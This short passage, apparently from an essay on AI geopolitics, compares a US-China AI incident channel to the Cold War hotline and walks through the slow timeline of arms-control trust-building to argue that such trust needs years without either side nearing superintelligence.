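Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests within weeks, but they had been negotiating over tests for years, so the hotline was not the cause. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972 and did not agree to inspections at each other's missile bases until 1987. The United States and China could build trust over a similar period only if neither came close to superintelligence in the meantime.
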